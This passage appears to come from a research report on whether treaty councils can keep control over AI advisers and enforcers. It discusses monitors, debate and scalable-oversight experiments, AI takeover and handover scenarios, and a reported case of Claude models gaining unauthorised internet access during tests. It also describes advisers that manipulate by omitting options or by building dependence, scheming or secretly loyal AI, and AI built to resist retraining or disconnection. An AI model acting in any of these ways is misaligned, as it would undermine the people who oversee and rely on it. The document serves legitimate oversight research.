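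Officials can easily defend against the voting trick. They can write down their full rankings before any vote, which would expose the circle in the group's preferences, and set the order of votes by a rule fixed in advance.

Leaving an option out is simpler than arranging votes, and it also works under consensus and on a president who decides alone. Perhaps all three officials' first choice would have been to ask the host government privately to shut the site down, but the adviser judged that this was unlikely to succeed and didn't mention it. They would then choose from the list, possibly unanimously, without noticing that anything was missing. Boudreaux told RAND that this kind of influence would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options AI had excluded.

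*AI 2027* describes a mild case of nominal control, in which the President makes his own decision but an AI system writes the list of options. In December 2027, stopping AI development is one of the options open to the American and Chinese governments. Two months later, the AI system Safer-3 gives the President three options: hold back and be overtaken, race ahead, or make a deal with China. A deal could include a slower pace, but a halt is no longer a separate option. The President chooses to race, although Safer-3 has described the deal as giving each side most of what it wants while avoiding the risk of war.

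Boudreaux sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. A council could do the same by having its staff list possible responses before the adviser reports, but the staff would need to know enough to think of the right ones.

### How reliance could grow

Even a careful council would deal with the same adviser for years. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models what happens over such a relationship when the AI can only talk. The key quantity, ε, is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it changes to

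ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η measures how strongly the message builds reliance and δ how quickly reliance fades. Oberman proves that as ε rises, the outcomes the person can guarantee, whatever the adviser says, get worse or at best stay the same. The proof assumes that the adviser is able to recommend anything the person could have done alone.

In the model, the adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent. The second earns less approval in that round, but users who defer to the adviser rate its later answers more highly. In Oberman's numerical example, a dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 units and closes a hundredth of the remaining gap to full reliance. Full reliance would add one unit of approval per round. An adviser that values each round 5 percent less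 than the one before never builds dependence in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen.

If the sessions never end and reliance never fades, Oberman's formulas imply that this adviser would keep building reliance until the user followed its advice about 47 percent of the time. An adviser that discounted each round by only 1 percent would continue until the user followed it about 90 percent of the time. No single message has to be harmful, since even advice to carry on as before can build reliance, so a safety check at launch would find nothing wrong. Limiting the system to answering questions doesn't help if its developers have trained it to please the people who ask.

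Nobody has measured these quantities for real officials. In the model, a user either obeys the advice or does what they would have done anyway. This leaves out users who learn something from the advice and then choose something else, like a driver who hears the recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Officials who do their job well should use advice in much the same way, so the model may exaggerate what they would lose.

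Oberman finds that a fixed cap on influence limits how much a person's guarantees can shrink, and that regular resets can remove the incentive to build dependence. Neither reverses the effects the adviser has already had. Resets would also be hard for a council to carry out. Its technicians could wipe the AI's memory every month, but the members would keep their habit of deferring to it. People would have to enforce a cap, and Oberman points out that they would be using AI too.

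### A state that no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a similar worry to whole societies, and argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Governments have needed taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content even where votes counted for little. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the revenue, that reason weakens. States that live on oil money already depend less on their citizens. This could happen without any AI system plotting it, because each ministry and company can automate for sensible reasons of its own. People's losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics would then reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them.

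If humans kept control of enforcement, the state would still depend on soldiers and police, but this would be only a limited check on the government. Soldiers and police are a small part of the population, and a government with large revenues from AI could afford to keep them loyal while neglecting everyone else, as some oil states have done with oil revenues.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the main reply in the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Greenblatt assumes that developers can reliably make an AI system serve a particular person's intentions at little extra cost. Presidents, shareholders and legislators, Greenblatt argues, would then ask their advisers where a proposed arrangement was likely to lead, and would choose a different one if told they would lose power. They would need only the wish to stay in charge, not altruism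 or agreement with rivals. Some people might deceive others about what was happening, but Greenblatt doubts that the very powerful would wait to ask for advice until their own organisations had already deluded them.

One of the paper's authors replied, in a comment on Mowshowitz's essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that even perfectly loyal AI representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. For example, two presidents might each hear from an honest adviser that both countries would be safer if neither raced, but that racing was still the better choice while the other might race. The authors' side also questioned how much leaders control today, arguing that prime ministers and chief executives mostly serve the needs of the institutions they head, and that one who acted on unwelcome advice might soon be replaced by someone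 who ignored it.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, added a difficulty he called the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An adviser that follows people's preferences won't give them wisdom they lack. If a leader would rather not question a cherished belief, a loyal AI won't challenge it, even if this ends in disaster. Developers could build an adviser that makes its users wiser whether or not they want it to. That might turn out better, but the developers would then have decided how the leader ought to think.

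Greenblatt's reply is persuasive about people who already have power but much less so about everyone else, and Greenblatt does not think it should reassure the typical person. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly finds that the most convincing versions of the disempowerment argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. A commenter on the original paper also thought that power was more likely to end up with a few humans, or with plainly misaligned AI, than to slip away from everyone. One of the paper's authors replied that they could picture serious disempowerment without a takeover, but conceded that the paper had not fully explained how the two were related. The commenter, still unsure, asked for a concrete story in which even shareholders lose their purchasing power and no politician can win by promising to feed people.

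If a treaty council is served by honest AI, real control is more likely to stay with a small group than to be held by nobody. The parliaments and voters that group is supposed to answer to would have only nominal control. In the 2028 election campaign in *AI 2027*, the opposition candidate argues that Congress, not an unelected committee, should control the AI systems. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and most of the public accepts this.

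### Whether following good advice gives up control

A patient who takes a doctor's advice hasn't lost control of her life. On this view, the Oversight Committee did nothing wrong, since its members considered the reasons and changed their minds. If an adviser is always right, a council that overruled it to prove its own independence would make worse decisions.

Oberman's way of measuring power helps explain why this answer is incomplete. Oberman counts the good an adviser actually does, but also considers what the person it advises could still secure if the adviser turned hostile. Oberman takes this second consideration from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. A slave with a kind master is unfree in this sense, even if the master never interferes. The Committee became less free when it could no longer judge Safer-4's proposals,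 though every proposal may have been good.

That standard can be too demanding. Everybody depends on experts who could harm them, and no government could function if it relied only on what its ministers personally understood. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a more practical standard, under which people need not supervise every action or understand every component, but must be able, through their institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. Temporary delegation doesn't amount to a permanent loss of control. A council that accepted 99 recommendations out of 100 could pass this test if it had chosen the objectives and could replace the adviser. A council that rejected ten could still fail if it couldn't replace the adviser and the rejections concerned trivial matters.

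The comparison with a doctor also depends on the patient being able to get a second opinion from a doctor who trained elsewhere. A council could do the same only if someone other than its AI adviser could read the evidence.

Human control also depends on what the AI advises on. A council could accept an AI system's estimate that a violation is 72 percent likely and still decide for itself how certain it must be before it bombs a building. If the system also proposes that threshold, and the members adopt it because they have never regretted following its advice, they have delegated a value judgment as well as a factual one.

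A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* said that complete deference would go well only if the AI systems met three conditions. They would have to be wise and competent on open-ended questions whose answers are extremely hard to check, genuinely try to do what people want on those questions, and not seek power for themselves. The commenter thought the first two conditions might be bigger obstacles than the third. A good record at counting chips or reading power data wouldn't show that an adviser met these conditions. The council would therefore have reason to keep the open-ended questions for itself, even if it relied on AI for nearly everything else.

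## The case for giving AI part of the enforcement power

Some people who want humans to keep deciding open-ended questions would still put AI in charge of the most dangerous weapons. The AI Futures Project's Plan A ends this way. Governments do all the enforcing during the 2030s, but only until researchers are very certain that their AI systems are fully aligned, which the Project guesses could happen around 2040. The dangerous period would then end with governments handing AI what Alexander calls, in *Introducing Plan A*, the "sovereignty layer" of government, while people keep the "policy layer".

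### The transfer in 2040

After the transfer, an American president or a Chinese leader would still make the day-to-day decisions, but AI would have the final say over the few capabilities that can destroy a country, above all nuclear weapons. Alexander imagines a case where someone attempts a coup and tries to launch the missiles for no reason, but the aligned AI that controls them refuses.

This arrangement reverses the roles in a treaty council, where AI supplies the analysis and people control the use of force. Alexander argues that human control is a safeguard while nobody can tell whether an AI system is trustworthy, but that the main source of danger changes once alignment is solved. He attributes the dangers that would remain, such as coups, broken agreements and nuclear war, to "misaligned humans doing bad things", which would make the people who control force the most likely point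 of failure.

His example is an easy case. An order to bomb a suspected secret data centre is harder, because it could count as ordinary policy or as a use of sovereign force, and somebody has to decide which. If the AI decides, it sets the limits of its own power. Constitutional courts do this too, but they need other people to carry out their rulings, whereas this AI would already control the missiles.

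Human enforcement also gets harder over time, because training a dangerous AI takes less and less hardware. Alexander warns that once a university's computers are enough to train one, policing a deal could require authoritarian controls. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's argument against a permanent halt: treaties don't last, so it is better to resume development early in good conditions than later in a chaotic race.

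A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* applied similar reasoning to all weapons of mass destruction, and thought a few hundred more years of human control would probably end in annihilation. If the chance of such a catastrophe is half a percent a year, it comes to about 5 percent over ten years and about 78 percent over three hundred. A transfer to AI with a 10 percent chance of going disastrously wrong then looks more dangerous than ten more years of human control, but much less dangerous than three hundred.

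However, governments can delay the transfer of power without ruling it out. If another year of research would reduce the chance of a disastrous transfer from 10 to 8 percent, and waiting that year carries a half percent risk, they should wait. They should go ahead only when another year would reduce the risk of the transfer by less than the risk of waiting. Alexander describes the same trade-off in general terms, and thinks the right delay is decades rather than centuries. Nobody can measure either risk well, so two governments could accept this rule and still disagree by fifty years about when to act.

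The transfer would not have to lead straight to superintelligence, which Alexander treats as harder to align. An alignment method that works for AI at the level of top human experts may fail for something far more capable. In the scenario, the AI systems take over in 2040 and soon start an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI. Alexander says this happens so soon only to keep the story moving, and that the systems should have until 2100 if they need it. There would be much less reason to hurry with AI guarding against war and broken agreements.

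The AI Futures Project is more tentative about this step than about monitoring chips. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, notes that the project's story makes the handover seem likely to go well, but that the writers appear careful not to call it wise. One of them wrote, in the discussion of the project's announcement, that by this point "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". The same writer conceded that making AI good enough at philosophy might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

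### A promise that outlasts the leaders who made it

AI enforcement might also allow some agreements that humans can't make with each other. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay that credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, applies it to the "Thucydides trap", in which a declining power fights a rising one before it is too late. The essay draws on the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. Fearon pointed out that because war is destructive, there is almost always a settlement both sides would prefer. States may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep to it.

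For example, suppose an older state and a rising one dispute something worth 100, nearly all of which will come in later years. The older state would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is therefore worth 60 to the older state and 20 to the rising one. If they split the prize 70 to 30, each is better off by 10.

In five years, however, the rising state will have better AI, and the odds will be reversed. It could then threaten war and demand a new split. War would be worth only 20 to the older power by then, so it would have to accept little more than that. The rising state can promise now not to do this, but its leaders, who may be different people by then, will gain by breaking the promise. The older power can therefore expect 60 from fighting now or about 20 from waiting, so it attacks, although both sides would have preferred to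 keep the 70–30 split.

Suppose that both states first give control of their major weapons to AI systems built to uphold the original split. When the balance shifts, the rising state's leaders may want to threaten war, but the AI won't fight for them. The older power can foresee this, so it no longer has a reason to attack. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo suggests that America and China might use AI this way to guarantee each other's sovereignty permanently. Otherwise they could be stuck in an arms race involving robots, weapons of mass destruction and extremely persuasive AI. He thinks both could trust suitably designed AI, even though neither could trust the other's humans to keep their word.

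*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* also concludes that the best way to reduce the risk of such a war would be for countries to commit credibly to not misusing superintelligence, though this would be very difficult. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* lists the ways AI systems might bind themselves and the practical problems with them. The ability to make binding commitments can also do harm, because it makes threats as believable as promises. For example, a state could build an AI that will attack unless its neighbour gives up a province, and the neighbour could not hope for the attack to be called off.

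### What both sides would need to verify

The argument depends on the AI keeping the promise in untested situations, including a crisis in which breaking it looks attractive. Scher and colleagues conclude from documented misbehaviour that today's training methods do not produce agents that people could trust with the power to take over. In Plan A's scenario, alignment is a science by 2038, and developers can write an AI's goals directly into its code instead of hoping that training produces them. Alexander's best case is a more mathematical kind of AI that researchers can prove is aligned.

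The scenario also relies on lie detectors that, from about 2037, work on both AI systems and people. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* gives them roughly a 70 percent chance of arriving in time, but worries about AI systems that wrongly believe they are aligned. Such a system could pass the test because it would not be lying.

Reliable lie detection for humans would be a partial alternative to AI enforcement. Leaders could prove that they were not cheating, and anyone who refused the test would need a good excuse. But a president who passes can't vouch for whoever wins the election eight years later, and the leaders of the rising state in the example might sincerely intend to keep their promise, then change their minds once the state's position improves.

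Both states would also have to inspect the AI and confirm that the system they inspected was the one connected to the weapons. An AI is in principle easier to inspect than a foreign leader, because both states could examine its code and internal numbers. But developers still produce AI through training, and nobody can reliably tell from the billions of resulting numbers whether an AI will keep a promise. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden arsenals, since the AI can only withhold weapons it controls.

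After the inspection, neither government could be allowed to retrain the AI, replace it or disconnect it from the missiles. The AI, or the people guarding it, would have to resist a president who tried. In most other settings, safety researchers would consider an AI that resisted its own government dangerous.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

Kokotajlo expects most leaders to trust AI too early and let it make decisions too late. Companies might let AI automate their research, and governments might build it into their armed forces, before they could rule out that it was secretly plotting against them. Meanwhile, officials might insist on approving decisions long after their approval did little except slow things down. AI systems would then be able to take over, but would not be allowed to solve many of the problems they could solve.

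A treaty that reserves every strike for humans could produce this mixture if the AI also monitors the chips and designs its own successor. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this would be a mistake, since people might reasonably keep decisions from an honest AI whose aims differed from theirs. He also mentions the opposite arrangement, in which AI eventually makes the big decisions but other AI systems watch it so closely that it could never take over.

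In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt describes what it would take to rely on AI safely. Full deference here means letting AI do nearly all the work of building and aligning its successors, dealing with outside threats, and making strategic decisions. The AI must be wise, well-intentioned and not scheming. It must also remain "corrigible", meaning open to correction by some group of people or an institution that people ultimately run. Humans would still decide long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth.

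The AI wouldn't have to be perfect at first. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that each generation of AI makes the next one wiser and better aligned. A system that started outside the basin might pass on its faults or make them worse. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but much less sure how hard it would be to reach.

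Greenblatt would start with AI only slightly more capable than the work requires, and no more capable than top human experts, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. People could also hand over tasks in stages, for instance by letting AI do safety research while they kept control of strategy. If the initial AI is good enough, Greenblatt puts its chance of managing the risks at above 90 percent, even with only about a month's lead over rival projects and other dangers. That estimate doesn't cover whether people could make the initial AI good enough, and most of the analysis assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming. Greenblatt is mainly discussing a rushed handover, which carries huge risks, and would much prefer to have more time.

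Greenblatt's demand for corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts human correction, conflicts with the commitment argument. If the American government can correct the AI, a future president could change it to get out of a promise it was meant to enforce. An AI that nobody can correct could hold both governments to the promise, but it would also go on enforcing any mistake its designers made. A possible compromise is an AI that accepts changes only when both governments agree.

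### Giving AI the moral decisions too

Plan A leaves policy with people, but *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes eventually transferring nearly all high-stakes decisions to AI. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues that AI could be more virtuous and intelligent than people and could make decisions that come too fast for humans to handle. The blogger also argues that every past society has made terrible moral mistakes and that ours probably has too. AI that merely copied today's values could make such mistakes permanent, so the blogger favors AI that keeps reflecting on its values and might discover the mistakes.

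The essay sets conditions for the transfer. There must be strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming. They must be good at moral philosophy and willing to change their minds, but their preferences must be stable, changing only for good reasons. They must also be intelligent enough for the decisions they take on and have proved themselves in smaller responsibilities, such as running a company.

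Bentham's Bulldog opposes giving humans a permanent veto, comparing it to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, and they find out within hours who was right. In politics, people often need a veto because the other side has different goals, however skilled it is. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that asking AI for advice would not be enough, since people most strongly resist the moral changes they most need to make. If so, AI would be most useful where the public was least willing to obey it, and it would be hard to get the public's consent to give AI power.

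Critics object that giving AI enforcement power would disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds may be digital, and that keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise them instead. The essay cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one. It proposes giving them political rights, so that power would pass to AI much as it passes from one generation to the next. It also suggests that democracy may be valuable mainly because it produces good decisions, and notes that societies already elect representatives and deny children the vote. It argues that an AI that reasoned better than people would recognise that disenfranchisement was wrong, if it was.

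This answer is weaker for the near future than for the distant one. It depends on vast numbers of digital minds existing, being conscious, and having interests that the AI in charge would take seriously, which doesn't explain why people in 2040 should give up control of their police. Bentham's Bulldog also offers a compromise in which humans keep the solar system, where they could go on controlling enforcement on Earth, and reflective AI decides what happens in the rest of space.

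### If the enforcer is flawed or captured

Officials may be unable to remove a flawed AI enforcer if it controls the weapons they would need, whereas they can stop listening to a flawed adviser. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even Plan A would carry roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Mowshowitz describes the scenario's ending as passing the torch to AI and hoping that people got it right the first time. He and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the people who wrote the scenario would too.

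Both governments might also approve an enforcer that works perfectly but answers to neither of them, if its developers had given it the kind of secret loyalty described in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that every plan of this kind has a close variant that gives power to whoever carries it out, and that those people would always have reason to choose the variant. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo defended Plan A by arguing that its transparency and its spread of advanced AI make such abuse harder.

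Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring the leading AI systems from several rival companies to agree before they act, while human and AI investigators check for collusion. This would make it harder for one company to take control of the enforcer, provided the systems didn't share a hidden flaw. It would also make action slow and easy to block, which suits a veto over nuclear weapons better than a duty to punish a violation.

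A narrower transfer would carry less risk. Launching missiles could require both a human order and the AI's consent. A captured AI could not then start a nuclear war on its own, though it could still leave a country defenceless by refusing to let it retaliate. A shared veto would be enough to stop the rising state in the earlier example from using its missiles to threaten its neighbour, but the AI could not use it to destroy a secret data centre whose owner refused to close it.

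### Taking the power back

Bentham's Bulldog says an early transfer of power should be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. Bentham's Bulldog also says leaving power with humans isn't necessarily safer, since they have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

An aligned AI might even offer to return power, for example if it concluded that too few people had agreed to the transfer or that the emergency justifying it was over. It might also find that it could not do the job without becoming more capable, and that nobody could guarantee it would stay trustworthy if it did. An AI might conceivably discover that it was misaligned and still be honest enough to say so.

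A scheming or captured AI would do none of this, so people would need a way to take power back without its consent. They might keep physical keys to the weapons, or design the AI's chips to stop working unless people regularly renewed permission. They would also need officers and officials who kept up their skills by occasionally running real operations, although this would look like a waste of money as long as the AI performed well.

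Any right to take power back also weakens the promise the AI was built to keep. If either government can take power back alone, the agreement lasts only as long as both want it. If both must consent, a government that has secretly captured the AI will refuse. The transfer could instead expire after a fixed term unless both governments renewed it, but then the rising state could wait for the term to end and demand its new split.

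## Can people check advice from AI that knows more than they do?

Plans that keep AI as an adviser depend on people being able to catch at least some of its mistakes, even if it knows far more than they do. People can do this for some kinds of advice. Someone who can't find a key can still easily check a friend's suggestion that it is in the kitchen drawer. But if the friend predicts that the key will go missing again next year, the person has to wait to find out whether the friend is right.

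### What a council could check

Suppose a treaty council's AI adviser reports 4,000 undeclared chips in a particular warehouse. Inspectors can go there and count them without understanding how the system found them. If the report is false, the council has wasted a trip and annoyed a government. The council can therefore order an inspection on fairly weak evidence, and seize the chips once inspectors have found them.

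A claim that those chips trained a forbidden model last month is harder to check, because the training is over. But the training would have left traces, such as power records, logs and perhaps the model itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also lets inspectors repeat declared computations to see whether the results match. The adviser could prove some claims mathematically, such as that the monitoring software never deletes a record, and a simple program could check every step of the proof. Someone would still have to check that the proof addressed the claim the council cared about. Sanctions and orders to surrender hardware would rest mostly on evidence like this. The council would need skilled technicians to examine it, but they would not have to be as capable as the AI.

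In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026), Jain, Khurana and colleagues observe that AI agents do best where tests, proof checkers or simulators can easily check their work. They contrast this with decisions where people disagree about the goals, results arrive late and have several possible causes, and mistakes are hard to reverse. A forecast that a government will break the treaty next year has all of these problems, and so does a judgement that a strike won't start a war. The council has to decide before it knows whether the forecast is right, and acting on it may make that impossible to find out. If the council bombs a data centre, for example, it can't learn whether the owner would have given in to sanctions.

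To justify a strike, the council has to believe that the building contains the chips, that they are being used to train a forbidden model, and that nothing milder will stop the training in time. Inspectors could confirm that the chips are there, and technicians could probably confirm the training. But whether milder measures would work is a matter of judgement, so the most violent decisions depend heavily on the advice that people are least able to check.

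Jain and colleagues suggest listing the premises behind a decision and marking each one as established or contested. The software would then block action until every essential premise was established, unless the expert in charge explicitly overrode the block and the system recorded the risk. They illustrate the idea with a physics tutor and have not tested it. For a council, it might stop members from treating the forecast as a fact just because the rest of the briefing had turned out to be true, though it would not make the forecast more accurate.

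Even when people can't check a claim, they can ask whether they have good reason to defer. Some philosophers argue that if an authority is more reliable than you are, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your own judgement will make you less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this for AI and thinks people should normally defer to a system that has proved more reliable than they are, but should hold back when the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system, when there are signs of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they have evidence that the system probably did not consider. A council could use these exceptions as a checklist, but it would need evidence from outside the AI to recognise most of them.

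### Experiments with less informed judges

Researchers call the problem of supervising a more capable AI system "scalable oversight". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a simple version of it on 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first, talked to an OpenAI chatbot from 2023, and then answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually right but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its own answer was correct for three of the four.

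Talking to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by copying its answers. Each participant had one question that the chatbot had answered wrongly, 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the correct answer, so participants didn't have to find the error themselves. In 40 others, they noticed the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the correct answer from what it told them. Participants therefore exercised real oversight on only about a fifth of the questions where it was needed.

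Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They deferred to it less and did better on the questions it had got wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. In a second experiment, people checked longer answers from GPT-4 by researching them online. This made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, which fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook problems it has not flagged.

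Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from an earlier experiment with more hopeful results. They concluded that its participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The participants in their own study were amateurs who spent about seven minutes on each question. A council's staff would include specialists and might have weeks, but their adviser would also be far more capable than a chatbot from 2023.

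In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a more structured method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. In early experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and was less reliable when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

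More recent evidence from human judges is moderately encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them would know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again after reading it. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject.

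Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser, assigned to defend the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another afterwards did not improve accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judgements were that confident.

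Guessing would have been right half the time, so 58 or even 65 percent accuracy is far too low to justify a strike. The judges were members of the public reading about 600 words, and trained analysts might do much better. But the experiment made the judges' task easier in one respect, because one debater always argued for the correct answer. A council's two advisers might both be wrong, or both leave out the most important fact.

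### Using weaker AI as the judge

A council could ask an older AI system, which its staff had studied for years, to check a newer, more capable one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and defended a solution, and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution.

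The critic helped in three of the five pairs, raising the judge's score for recognising both correct and incorrect solutions by between 7 and 16 points. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs where the critic made no difference, it was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic was involved, summarising the disagreement instead.

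A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. A council with little time could therefore get one independent critique of every important report and have its staff test the specific objections. But the results come from only five pairs of models, and every task had an answer that a program could check, so they apply more to evidence like power records and computer logs than to political forecasts.

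Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges, with less success than they had with people. Debate improved the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. They also had panels of judges discuss the debates. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, compared with only 8.6 percent for those who were wrong. In panels that mixed different models, those who were right gave up their answer 11.1 percent of the time, and those who were wrong 27.8 percent. A council that wanted a panel of AI judges would do better to mix models.

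An adviser might also win officials over by being persuasive rather than right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved people's views on British policies 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to charity. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. However, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. The participants were taking an online survey, whereas trained officials have colleagues to consult,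 files to check and a duty to explain their decisions. But officials would also deal with the same adviser for years, often on questions where they started with no firm view.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an honest and very accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if real violations are rare. Suppose a monitoring system reviews 10,000 reports from data centres, 10 of which conceal violations. It catches 99 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent reports. On average, it will flag 9.9 of the 10 violations and 99.9 of the 9,990 innocent reports, so only about 9 percent of its roughly 110 alarms will be real.

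A council that heard its monitor was "99 percent accurate" might assume that each alarm was 99 percent certain. If it sent inspectors to all 110 sites, it would find nearly every violation but make about a hundred wasted visits. Such alarms are a good reason to inspect but a terrible reason to strike, because bombing every site would destroy about a hundred data centres where no violation had occurred.

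Catching the last 1 percent of violations would hardly change these figures, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would reduce false alarms to about ten, so half of all alarms would be real. Fewer false alarms would also help in practice, because inspectors who have made a hundred pointless visits may stop looking hard, and governments that have hosted them may stop cooperating.

Anthropic ran a real search of this kind in 2026 and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-run search first identified roughly 141,000 relevant transcripts, in which the company found three incidents. The search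 had missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and identified a fourth incident among them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years, so the company had an obvious reason to use AI. But this meant Claude was checking the records of Claude models, and the gap in the earlier search was discovered only because people were preparing to show the material to outsiders.

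### When two advisers make the same mistake

A second opinion helps most when the second adviser makes different mistakes from the first. If each adviser is wrong a fraction *p* of the time, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Two advisers who are each wrong 10 percent of the time will both be wrong in 1 percent of cases if their errors are independent. If their errors correlate at 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. On a yes-or-no question, two advisers who are both wrong agree, and a council would probably take their agreement as confirmation.

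| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 4.1% | 8.3% |

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower the correlation. Among human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The study measured how far forecasts missed, not how often yes-or-no answers were wrong, so the last row of the table is only an illustration. That row suggests that a council would be barely better off with two AI advisers that agreed than with one.

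Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a base architecture. The most capable advisers a council could choose might therefore be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

Correlated errors also make false alarms much harder to filter out. Suppose a second monitor, as accurate as the first, reviews the 110 alarms. If its errors are independent, it will confirm nearly all the real violations and only about one false alarm, so 91 percent of the confirmed alarms will be real. If its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first monitor's, it will confirm about 50 of the false alarms, and only 16 percent of the confirmed alarms will be real.

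### Getting a second opinion that is really independent

The obvious remedy is to use AI advisers from rival companies and countries, as the AI Futures Project's Plan A does. This should help with secret loyalties, because an American developer and a Chinese one are unlikely to plant the same loyalty. It will help less with ordinary mistakes. The council should have each adviser answer before seeing any other adviser's answer. It should also check how often the advisers have been wrong on the same cases, which requires a stock of old cases where people have since established the truth.

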